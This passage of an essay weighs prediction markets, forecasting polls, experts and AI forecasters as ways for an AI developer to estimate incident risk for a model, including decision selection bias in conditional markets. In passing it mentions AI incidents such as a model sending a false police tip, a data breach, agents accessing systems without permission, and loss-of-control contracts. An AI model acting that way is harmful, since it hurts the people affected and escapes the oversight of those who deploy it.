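| What news means for the economy | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | $13,000 in late 2025 |
| Whether leaders do what they say | 184 | $173 million | $44,200 |
| AI progress | Some dozens | $25 million | Not given |

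The AI figure is about 5 cents for every $100 traded on the two exchanges over roughly the same period. These markets mostly concern which company will have the top model on a given date. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" markets, for example, settle by the rankings on Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. Schwarz considers the AI markets too low in quality to help a customer choose a supplier or a policymaker choose a rule.

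He gives no separate figure for contracts on AI incidents. Such contracts exist, including one on Mantic about a loss of control by the end of 2026, but nobody seems to have published how many there are or how much money is in them. Even Polymarket's broader science category is small. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counted 20,330 science markets there, against 357,359 on sport, and the science markets also had much less trading.

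Schwarz compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the eventual outcomes, using the Brier score and a measure of whether events priced at, say, 70% happened about 70% of the time. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets he found no statistically significant relationship between trading and accuracy. He suggests that entertaining topics may draw money from people who know little, or that a few large bettors may make a market look busier than it is.

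The result for long markets is encouraging for a contract that runs until 31 December, but it is only a correlation. People may bet more on questions that are easier to forecast. If so, paying for more trading on M might not improve the price.

Kalshi's COVID-19 markets are a closer parallel to M than the markets on wars and interest rates. Starting in July 2021, Kalshi ran weekly contracts on case numbers and vaccinations, settled by clear official figures. The contracts averaged $8,000 each. One asked whether Germany would have more than 35,000 cases in the week ending 28 December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and settled as Yes. Events priced at 3% should sometimes happen, but Schwarz counts several big misses. As far as he could tell, no hospital system or public health agency ever used the prices.

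He concludes that public markets can monitor risks but not detect them, because a story must already be large before enough people will trade on it. D needs to detect failures of M, and will already have heard about one by the time the public is excited about it.

### Paying for more trading

Works in Progress argues that markets on serious topics need a subsidy, and gives three reasons why subsidies are rare. First, people who don't pay for a market can still learn its prices, so those who benefit can leave others to fund it. Second, a crowd costs more than a single team. Third, institutions can hire analysts instead, who also explain their reasoning. The first reason matters less for M, because D has enough at stake to pay for the market alone, but the other two apply in full.

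The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded DAGGRE, a market on foreign events that ran from September 2011 to May 2013. Hanson (2013) reports in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that it had about 300 users a month and 100 open questions, with $3,000 a month in payments that didn't depend on performance. That is roughly three users per question, which may be enough if the market has an automated market maker and one of the three knows something about the question.

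The preferred option in the June 2026 proposal for funded AI markets is to pay traders who post offers. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) cites Kalshi's existing market maker and liquidity incentive programmes. Subsidised offers narrow the spread, which makes research more profitable for everybody else. But professional traders would still lose money to D's engineer, so they'd want more money to quote prices on M than on inflation. The automated market maker can't withdraw. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) finds it worth its cost when other traders are scarce, and notes that exchanges such as Polymarket switched to ordinary lists of offers once enough traders had arrived. D's contract may never attract enough traders to make that switch.

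AI traders could make research cheaper. The AI forecasters that FutureSearch entered in a play-money market in January 2024 did better than most of the human traders, using models that are now very dated. If an AI agent could run useful tests on M for $20, the $64 from the earlier example would cover them, and *b* could stay at $10,000. Grossman and Stiglitz's model also predicts that prices become more informative when research gets cheaper.

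An agent with public access to M still can't see the hospital's records or the monitor that D's team switched off. Agents built on the same few models might make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them could add little information beyond what one provides. If AI forecasters supply most of the knowledge in the price, D could skip the market and ask them directly. Schwarz expects most people to do this, because a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions. The main reason to keep the market would then be to learn from people who know something the agents can't look up.

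A sponsor can also combine related contracts in one market. Suppose D wants estimates for ten yes-or-no questions about M, covering dosing errors, deleted records and so on. Ten separate markets with *b* at $10,000, each opening at 50%, could cost up to ten times $6,931, or $69,315. A combined market would cover all 1,024 possible combinations of answers. By the general formula in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), its maximum loss is *b* ln 1,024, which is also $69,315. For the same maximum loss, D would also learn how the risks are connected, such as how much more likely a reported incident becomes if M makes dosing errors.

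The nurse could then trade only on dosing errors, which she understands, and the program would adjust the price of a reported incident for her. She could also bet on what would follow from a dosing error without changing the estimated chance of one. Hanson proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule has this property. The main obstacle is that keeping all the prices consistent can become impractically slow as the number of questions grows. A computer can easily handle ten questions, but a market covering every model, customer and type of failure would have to ignore most of the possible connections between them, and somebody at D would have to decide which ones to leave out.

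## How accurate markets, forecasting polls and experts have been

A market on model M would probably need a subsidy, so D would want to know whether the market price would be more accurate than the answers D could get by asking people directly. In the best experiments, which concern world politics, accuracy depended more on who the people were than on whether they traded or stated probabilities.

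### The Good Judgment experiments

The Good Judgment Project ran play-money markets alongside forecasting polls for several years. It randomly assigned most volunteers to one or the other, because people who choose to trade may differ from people who choose to answer polls. The questions covered geopolitics, economics and public health, and about half settled within 82 days. In these studies the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

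The first large comparison of prediction markets and forecasting polls, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), covered 261 events over two seasons, with more than 2,400 participants. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll answers. But team polls beat the market when their answers were combined using a formula that depends heavily on forecasters' track records. The polls' lead was largest early in long-running questions.

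D could average five specialists' estimates tomorrow, but polls that took a plain average were less accurate than the market. To run the kind of poll that was more accurate than the market, D would need to know which specialists had been accurate before, and few people have a record of forecasting AI incidents.

The market in that study used an ordinary list of offers. In the second season, the project also ran a market with Hanson's automated market maker. Atanasov and colleagues compared the two over 147 questions, with 1,343 traders randomly split between them. The automated market scored 0.211 and the ordinary one 0.245. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time.

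Hanson designed his market maker for thin markets, and the ordinary market did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders. It also lagged early on but had almost caught up by the time a question closed. However, the link between the number of traders and the size of the gap was weak, and traders chose which questions to trade. A typical question attracted 70 to 80 traders, far more than a contract on M might. The result is a good reason to use an automated market maker for M, but D can't use it to work out how accurate the price would be with three traders.

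In the final season, Atanasov and colleagues compared superforecasters with ordinary forecasters on 136 questions. Both markets used the automated market maker, and both polls used teams and the full formula.

| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Using superforecasters improved the score by about 21%, although the ordinary groups were more than three times as large. The average difference between markets and polls was a third as big and could have been due to chance. Even a plain average of the superforecasters' answers scored 0.166, better than ordinary forecasters scored with the formula. With just two of the ten superforecaster teams, or 24 to 28 people, the plain average scored 0.176.

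The superforecasters' market prices were also too close to 50%. Moving them further away, with the same setting that the superforecaster poll used, improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161, almost equal to the poll's. So the traders probably knew about as much as the poll forecasters did, but the prices didn't fully reflect what they knew.

The project did not assign superforecasters to polls and markets at random, which weakens the comparison. Most of those already in polls chose to stay there, and most new superforecasters who had qualified through a market went into the market. Atanasov and colleagues think this may have helped the polls slightly, but they calculate that the markets would have needed a swing of about 25% to come out significantly ahead.

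The project needed thousands of volunteers and around 100 settled questions a season to identify its superforecasters, the top 2%. Polls ranked everyone else more consistently than markets did. The correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one lucky bet can give a trader a high rank for the season. But the best traders did as well as the best poll forecasters when the project later put them all in the same poll.

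D could not identify its own superforecasters from their record on AI incidents alone, because too few incidents settle each year. It could hire people with good records on other subjects, but it would have to assume that their skill carries over to AI.

### Whether prices contain everything traders know

*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) tested the theory behind markets more directly. The 535 traders in one Good Judgment market stated a probability each time they placed an order. The market and the "poll" therefore contained the same people, who saw the same prices at the same moment. If prices contain everything traders know, combining them with the stated probabilities should not make the forecasts more accurate.

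Across 113 yes-or-no questions, the market scored 0.227 and the plain average of the stated probabilities scored 0.283 (lower is better). Most of the difference came from including old answers and giving everyone equal weight. Keeping only the latest 20% of answers improved the average's score to 0.249. Weighting people by their past accuracy brought it to 0.217, and pushing the result away from 50% brought it to 0.210. That final score was slightly better than the market's, but not by a statistically significant amount.

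Dana and colleagues then averaged the market price with the combined probabilities. The average also scored 0.210, but it beat the price much more consistently, on 85% of the questions, and this time the improvement was significant. So the traders' questionnaire answers contained information that was missing from the price, possibly because a trader's effect on the price depends on how much she stakes, while the formula weighted people by their past accuracy.

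If D runs an internal market, it can easily apply this lesson by asking each trader for a probability and a reason along with the order. The reason might be more useful than the probability, since a trader could report a specific problem, such as the monitor being off.

All the people in these experiments worked mostly from public information. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports a separate comparison, in which superforecasters' combined forecasts were about 30% more accurate than those of the US intelligence community. The intelligence analysts had access to classified information and were trading in an internal prediction market.

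This result counts against the view that inside access determines who forecasts best, whether the insiders trade or sit on a panel. But inside information is likely to help more in forecasting AI incidents than elections. A newspaper reader can learn a great deal about whether a president will stay in office, while in August 2026 nobody outside Anthropic could have read about the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police.

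### Kalshi and Polymarket against the professionals

Play-money tournaments may understate how accurate traders are when real money is at stake. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's prices since 2022 with three standard sources: the Bloomberg consensus of economists, futures on the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and a New York Fed survey of professional forecasters.

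Kalshi did at least as well as the economists. On the day of each release, its median forecast of headline inflation missed by an average of 0.063 percentage points, against 0.081 for the Bloomberg consensus. That difference was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The two did not differ significantly on unemployment or on inflation without food and energy. Five months before a Federal Reserve meeting, Kalshi's errors were similar to those of the professional forecasters.

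The interest rate that Kalshi's traders thought most likely on the day before each meeting was always correct. The futures market was slightly less accurate, but the difference came from a single meeting in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders correctly leaned towards a half-point cut.

Kalshi's clearer advantage was speed. The New York Fed's survey comes out about every six weeks, whereas Kalshi's price for a July 2025 rate cut rose to 25% after two Federal Reserve officials gave speeches and fell again after a strong jobs report. D would like a price that moves like that when something goes wrong with M. But thousands of people follow inflation figures and Federal Reserve speeches, and traders find out every month whether they were right. Traders can also read the economists' forecasts before betting.

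This last advantage is even clearer in a study of company earnings. In September 2025, Polymarket introduced contracts on whether companies' profits would beat analysts' forecasts. A day before the announcements, the market correctly predicted 78% of outcomes and Wall Street analysts 62%, according to Gomez-Cram in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, a newspaper article about research he co-wrote.

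Traders in these contracts started with the analysts' published forecast and only had to judge whether it was too low. Large American companies beat those forecasts roughly three-quarters of the time, so someone who always answered "Yes" might have come close to 78%. Comparing Brier scores would show whether the traders knew more than how often companies usually beat forecasts.

Gomez-Cram also describes a second study, of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts that traded $13.7 billion between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of accounts made money consistently, and their trades accounted for most of the movement in prices towards the right answer. The other accounts supplied most of the trading volume but did not make prices more accurate, and the skilled traders profited from their losses.

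That resembles the tournament, where the top 2% of forecasters outdid everyone else, more than Hayek's tin market, where tens of thousands of people each contribute a little. On this evidence, the market's advantage is that it draws on the skilled minority without anybody having to choose them. But a contract on M may not attract enough of the other 97% for their losses to reward the skilled traders.

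Polymarket predicted central bank decisions less accurately than superforecasters did in Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*. The paper compared their forecasts for 25 meetings of the American, European, British and Japanese central banks, using 1,756 pairs of daily forecasts. Each forecast gave probabilities that the bank would raise, hold or cut its interest rate. The superforecasters had the better Brier score on 76% of days. With each meeting weighted equally, they scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126 (lower is better).

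Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' services. The small sample may matter more, because the 1,756 daily forecasts cover only 25 outcomes, and a forecaster who is right about one meeting gets credit for it every day for weeks.

The columnist Aaron Brown reanalysed the same data in an article that Advisor Perspectives republished. He found that the best combination, 60% superforecasters and 40% Polymarket, beat either one alone. Brown chose these weights after seeing the outcomes, so his result overstates the mixture's advantage. But Dana and colleagues gave prices and beliefs fixed equal weights, and their average also beat prices alone. D may therefore not have to choose between a market and a panel if it can afford both.

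Brown also found that both sides were too cautious at the extremes. Events they gave less than a 20% chance almost never happened.

In August 2026, the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, but she lost by less than half a percentage point. One of Kalshi's founders replied that "5% is not 0%", as reported in Grigera Naón (2026), *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*.

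This is a fair defence of a single price, and traditional pollsters had also expected Hong to win. The defence is weaker if a method misses repeatedly, and weaker still if all its misses are in the same direction.

### Scientists trading on each other's results

Most of these comparisons are between specialists and traders, but in replication markets the specialists do the trading. They bet on whether another team will get the same result when it repeats a published study.

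*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) reviews four projects on forecasting whether studies would replicate, covering 104 studies in psychology, economics and other social sciences. In each project, researchers from the field first answered a survey about the studies and then traded for about two weeks. In large replication projects in these fields, between 39% and 62% of results had held up, so outcomes were hard to predict without knowing something about the particular study. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. The survey averages were close to the market prices but somewhat less accurate.

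The markets had advantages over the survey that had little to do with trading. Nobody paid the researchers for accurate survey answers, and they gave those answers before seeing what their colleagues thought. A survey with rewards for accuracy and a round of discussion might have been as accurate as the markets.

These markets are a useful parallel because they depend on what Hayek called scientific knowledge. The traders had no private observations to draw on. They read the methods and statistics and judged whether the finding was sound, and trading seems to have been slightly more accurate than simply asking them. D could run the same kind of market on its own research. Traders might bet on whether a second team will confirm a laboratory finding that M ignores a certain safety instruction. The bet would settle in weeks, and the traders would be the people best placed to judge.

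### Forecasts of AI progress

The most thorough test of experts on AI began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and others specialized in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Between June and October they forecast the answers to 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had been settled, including several on how well AI would do on standard tests.

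The participants badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| AI milestone | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
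| Score on MMLU, an exam across many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong on all four questions. But the questions aren't independent, because a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain the errors in every row.

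On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

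If that result holds for incidents, D has little reason to prefer AI specialists to skilled generalists for estimating the probability, although it would still need specialists to explain what might go wrong. D would also do better to ask several people than to look for the best one. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's.

Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen.

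The tournament was originally meant to find out whose views on human extinction deserve more trust, and the organisers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show this. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument did little to narrow this eightfold gap. Short-term accuracy didn't show which group to believe either, because its correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk was close to zero.

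The institute compared its participants' forecasts with those of the public and with simple rules, but not with market prices. Manifold ran a market on whether an AI would win gold at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. A fair comparison would use its price on the days in 2022 when participants gave their forecasts, because a price from 2024 or 2025 would reflect AI progress that participants had not yet seen. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so there is no good evidence on whether traders would have been less surprised.

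Forecasters have made the same mistake more recently. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Kalshi's founder could again object that 5% is not 0%, but forecasters have now underestimated AI year after year. Alexander notes that some experts still dispute whether forecasters have a special problem with AI questions.

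The danger for D is that forecasters judge M by how often earlier, weaker models caused trouble. An agent that can work alone for a day can do things that no model in last year's incident reports could have attempted. More capable models may also be more reliable, so it isn't obvious whether a forecast for M would be too high or too low. But panelists or traders who are two years behind on what M can do will have trouble imagining how it might fail.

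### AI forecasters

AI systems can now answer the same questions. Metaculus regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The humans won by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by summer 2026 the teams were effectively tied. The humans' lead had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and was 0.26 in the summer, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

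Four professionals still scored higher than every bot. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the top ten, losing to the humans by about 12 points. As in the Good Judgment tournament, choosing good forecasters helped more than adding more of them.

AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots. AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026 (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI systems had taken first and second place when the summer cup ended in September. The autumn cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus, so it has no winner yet.

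ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, provides a third comparison. By July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters last answered questions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had already objected to this in early 2026, and also to the large share of questions that reward looking up data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the institute accepts the first objection and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

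AI forecasters are also much cheaper and faster. Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. D could ask an AI system a hundred questions about M every morning.

Their knowledge is more limited. The top system on ForecastBench, built by the company Cassi, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning before it produces the final forecast. Every step depends on written material that the system can find. In July 2026 no such material existed about the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the breach.

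After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, a good AI forecaster would still have raised their estimate of the chance that other companies had similar cases in their logs, as Anthropic did. That estimate would have been useful, but it gives D a rate for all developers, not for M in particular.

D could run an AI forecaster on its own computers and let it read the incident logs. The forecaster would then do the job of an expert panel, faster than any panel could. But the tests above covered only questions where the evidence is public, so they don't show how well AI forecasters do with confidential files.

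### What a test on AI failures would need

None of these studies compares a market with an expert panel on AI incidents. The fairest experiments give both methods much the same information, so they don't test the strongest argument for each, which is that a market can draw on the nurse's knowledge and a panel on D's files.

The markets at Google, Ford and the other companies come closer, because their traders were employees with inside knowledge and beat the official forecasts. The replication markets show that specialists can trade usefully on technical questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered AI, but it dealt with what models can do rather than what goes wrong when people use them.

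A proper test would put the same questions about deployed models to a prediction market and an expert panel on the same days. The panel would see the developer's confidential files, and the market would be open to staff and, if the law allowed, to customers. Comparing both with an AI forecaster restricted to public information could show how much the private knowledge improved the forecasts.

The test would also need many questions. Suppose the true chance is 30% every time, and one method always gives 30% while the other always gives 20%. On the scale from 0 to 1, the better method would lead by an average of 0.01 per question, but luck would typically shift the difference on a single question by about 0.09. The expected lead would reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for a significant result, after roughly 340 independent questions. If the true chance were 5% and the methods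 gave 5% and 3%, it would take about 1,900.

Serious incidents are too rare for this, but smaller failures might not be. Seven developers could each ask every week whether the next review of their logs will find that an agent accessed a system without permission. If the answers were close to independent, the developers would have 364 settled questions within a year.

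## Whether a conditional price predicts the effect of a decision

Researchers could score the forecasts in those tournaments because each event either happened or didn't. D can't check a forecast about safeguard S as easily, because it will release model M either with S or without it and will never see the result of the other choice. Conditional contracts give a price for each option, but a price that is a perfectly accurate forecast can still lead D to the wrong choice.

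### Hanson's proposal

In *Decision Markets*, Hanson (1999) followed his pair of bets on war by proposing similar estimates for other policies, such as how much crime to expect with gun control. He later designed a form of government based on this idea, called futarchy. Under the rule in *Futarchy*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal becomes law if betting markets clearly estimate that it would raise that measure.

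His reasoning resembles Hayek's worry about choosing experts. Some people usually know beforehand that a bad policy will fail, and governments ignore them. But a government can't just put those people in charge, because they might serve their own interests, and others would soon know more than they do.

According to conversation notes from Open Philanthropy (2014), Hanson also wanted a smaller test, with markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive left in the next quarter. He guessed that the markets would cost about $1 million to set up.

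### A hidden audit

Suppose D audits every model before deciding whether to release it, and keeps the result secret. 70% of models get a good result. D releases 90% of the models with a good result and 20% of those with a bad one. After release, 2% of the models with a good result fail, and 20% of those with a bad one do.

Of 1,000 models, 700 have a good audit. D releases 630 of them, and on average 12.6 fail. Of the 300 with a bad audit, D releases 60, and on average 12 fail. That is 24.6 failures among 690 released models, so a contract on failure, conditional on release, should trade at about 3.6 cents. If D released all 1,000 regardless of the audit, an average of 14 good-audit models and 60 bad-audit models would fail, for a failure rate of 7.4%.

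Statisticians write the first figure as P(failure | release), the chance of failure once we learn that D has released the model. The second is P(failure | do(release)), the chance of failure if someone makes D release it regardless of what the audit found.

The price of 3.6 cents correctly predicts how often D's releases fail. Although traders haven't seen the audit, they know D has, so they rightly take a release as evidence that the model is less likely to fail. But a regulator who took 3.6% to mean that audits were unnecessary would double the failure rate by abolishing them. A manager at D who has just read a bad audit should expect a 20% chance of failure.

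The problem is worse when D compares two options. Suppose D releases the other 310 models with safeguard S instead of holding them back, and S halves the risk whatever the audit found.

| Audit | Released without S | Failures | Released with S | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 630 | 12.6 | 70 | 0.7 |
| Bad | 60 | 12 | 240 | 24 |
| Total | 690 | 24.6 (3.6%) | 310 | 24.7 (8.0%) |

The "with S" contract should now trade at 8 cents and the "without S" contract at 3.6, because D mostly uses S on its worst models. Anyone who followed these prices would drop a safeguard that halves the risk of every model. (Patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards, and nobody concludes that hospitals should close intensive care.)

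Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias. The slides for his 2002 talk *Conditional Markets* already list it as a potential problem.

### Confounded markets

The blogger Anders_H gave a more general version in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015). In the example, Americans want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and the choice of president makes no difference in any of them, so the risk of an attack is 2 in 7 either way.

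Clinton wins in three of the states, one of which ends in an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which does. The conditional price of an attack is therefore a third if Clinton wins and a quarter if Bush wins. The gap comes from a confounder, a factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. Here the confounder is whether a rebellion overthrows North Korea's leader.

Anders_H considered correcting for the confounder with extra markets. D could list one contract for release after a good audit, at 2 cents, and another for release after a bad one, at 20. If the price of a third contract implied a 70% chance of a good audit, anyone could work out the 7.4% as a weighted average. But D would have to disclose the audit to settle the contracts, and traders would have to agree on what the confounders were. Ten yes-or-no confounders could require 1,024 contracts for each option, nearly all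 of which would end in refunds. One commenter replied that far fewer contracts would be enough if most of the factors didn't influence one another.

In 2022, dynomight found a possible case in a play-money market. Its prices implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have expected a no-fly zone to lead to clashes between NATO and Russian planes, or they may have seen it as a sign that NATO's leaders were in an aggressive mood and likely to do other dangerous things. The prices fit both explanations. Similarly, traders might think that a company willing to drop S is careless about much else.

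### The two coins

Anders_H thought that the problem would disappear if a government bound itself to follow the prices. In June 2025, dynomight argued that it wouldn't.

Suppose an organiser uses a market to choose which of two coins to flip. The organiser flips the coin whose contracts have the higher price, pays $1 on each of those contracts if it lands heads, and refunds all trades on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Coin A is therefore slightly more likely to land heads.

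But suppose traders might find out before the market closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise to $1 and the contract will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, the market will choose coin A, and everyone who bought B will get their money back. A contract on B is therefore worth much more than 59 cents. D would have the same problem choosing between a familiar filter that stops 60% of attacks and a new one that stops either all of them or none.

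Dynomight also claimed to prove that no change to the payouts can fix this. Two traders might agree that 2% of the models the market approves will fail, but disagree about the models it rejects. One thinks 20% of those would have failed, and the other thinks 50%. Any scheme that refunds trades on rejected models gives both traders the same expected payout, so they will offer the same price even though they disagree about the risk of releasing every model.

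The proof is sound, but it covers only schemes with refunds and doesn't show that the market will usually choose the wrong option. One reader pointed out that the incentive to overbid weakens as an option gets close to winning, because a trader whose bid causes the organiser to flip coin B can no longer count on a refund.

### Hanson's replies

In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that the prices in such examples would be badly biased. He traced the bias to information that comes out after traders set a price but before somebody makes the decision. The remedy is to prevent information from arriving in that interval.

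Dynomight had a harder version in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day the organiser has a 1 in 30 chance of making the choice and the same chance of revealing coin B, so the choice comes first half the time. A contract on B pays $1 with probability 59% and ends in a refund with probability 20.5%. Its fair price is therefore 0.59 ÷ 0.795, or about 74 cents, and the market would choose the worse coin. Hanson's answer is to run a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. This should work, but if D could withdraw M on any day, this would require a new market every day.

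In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argued that the bias is rarely strong enough to reverse the choice. He drew diagrams of a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, with different relationships between the share price if the executive stays and the share price if the executive goes. In most of them, following the prices led to the right choice, but he selected the relationships himself and had no data on real decisions. Companies audit models so that the release will depend on something outsiders don't know, which makes the bias more likely for model releases than in a typical case.

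### Following the prices, or informing them

Suppose D promises to follow the closing price and ignore everything else. If nobody who has read the audit trades, approval is no longer evidence that M is safe, and the incident contract should trade at 7.4 cents, which is the right answer to the causal question. But to keep the promise, D would have to ignore even a bad audit, and no sensible company would do that.

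The alternative is to make the price reflect the audit. Hanson recommends either letting the decision-makers trade or publishing what they know. If D publishes the audit before trading ends, the contract should move to 2 or 20 cents, which is the risk in either sense. But D then has to disclose its secrets, and an expert panel or an AI forecaster could read the same document.

Relying on the auditor to trade keeps the document private, but refunds weaken the incentive to trade on any option that D is unlikely to choose. D releases only a fifth of the models with a bad audit, so the exchange would refund the auditor's money four times out of five.

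D also has to avoid learning anything new after the market closes. Hanson suggests announcing the time of the decision, measuring the price over a short period, and paying more for information just beforehand. These steps don't help if D's board acts on a hunch that its members couldn't have published or traded on.

Some critics call futarchy parasitic. They argue that the market can create a misleading correlation without any hidden audit, and that traders profit from it while the organisation bears the losses from bad decisions. Their main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. Traders assume that a market would approve the bull only if the economy was strong, so approval is correlated with high welfare even though everyone knows the bull is a waste of money.

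An AI company could face this problem when it considers dropping human review of answers from a model, M. Suppose there is a 50% chance that M is sound.

| | Incident risk with review | Incident risk without review |
|---|---|---|
| M is sound | 2% | 3% |
| M is unsound | 20% | 24% |
| True average | 11% | 13.5% |
| Conditional price, if approval is a sign that M is sound | 16.4 cents | 7.2 cents |

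The last row assumes that the market approves dropping review 80% of the time if M is sound and 20% of the time if it isn't. Dropping review then looks much safer than keeping it, although it raises the risk whether or not M is sound.

The weak point is the 80% figure. The critics' model assumes the link between good conditions and approval instead of deriving it from how people trade. Their claim that the belief sustains itself and leaves nobody a profit from correcting it seems too strong. If the market is about to drop review, M is probably sound, and the risk with review is then only 5.6%. A trader could sell the "with review" contract at 16.4 cents and keep selling until its price fell below the other contract's. D would then keep review, the contracts would stand, and she would have sold them for more than they were worth. She would need a lot of money, though, and if someone outbid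 her at the last minute, she would get only refunds. In a thin market, the bad outcome could easily persist.

### Choosing at random

A trader might also lie to influence the choice. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that always choosing the option with the best forecast can reward false reports, and Wang and Pfeiffer explain that this holds whichever scoring rule the organiser uses.

Suppose D will choose whichever of two safeguards, S and T, has the lower predicted risk. The market's estimate is 4% for S, which is correct, and 20% for T. One trader knows the true figure for T is 6%. D pays $100,000 for each point of improvement in the Brier score.

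If she corrects T to 6%, D still chooses S and cancels the scores for T, so she earns nothing. But if she also raised S to 10%, D would choose T and cancel the scores for S, so her lie would cost her nothing. She would earn an expected $1,960 from her honest correction of T, and D would have the worse safeguard.

Yiling Chen and colleagues found a way round this. D publishes a rule that turns the final prices into probabilities, so that even the worst-looking option has some chance, and then draws the decision at random. It multiplies each payment by 1 divided by the probability of the option it drew:

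payment = (score after the trade − score before it) ÷ probability of the chosen option

If D has a 95% chance of choosing S and a 5% chance of choosing T, a correction to T counts one time in twenty but pays twenty times as much. The trader's expected gain from correcting T is 0.05 × 20 × $1,960, which is $1,960 again, however the prices affect D's choice. Raising S from 4% to 10% would now cost her $360 on average, so she does best by telling the truth.

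This also solves the confounding problem if D follows the draw. The decision then depends only on the prices and a random number, so it can't depend on a hidden audit.

The difficulty is the size of the bets. The honest trader who correctly put the risk at 6% loses about $487,000 if D draws T and an incident follows. The chance of this is only 0.3%, but few people would accept it for an expected gain of $1,960. Wang and Pfeiffer designed a version with ordinary contracts, in which traders can lose only what they paid. A Yes contract on T would pay $20 instead of $1, and if D drew S, buyers of T would lose their stakes instead of getting refunds. This moves the larger risk to the sponsor. Someone who bought 10,000 contracts on T could collect $200,000, and the sponsor can't be sure that any sum it sets aside beforehand will be enough.

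Hanson prefers that a company randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, because cancelling a good idea usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. A reader of *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the contracts would have to be conditional on the random rejection, and the audit example shows that they would.

Suppose the change is to drop S, and D randomly keeps S on 5% of the models that would otherwise have lost it. The ordinary "with S" price falls only from 8 cents to about 7.3, because most models with S are still the bad ones. A separate contract that counts only the models that randomly kept S would trade at 1.8 cents, compared with 3.6 for "without S". Those two prices correctly show that S halves the risk for the models from which D would drop it.

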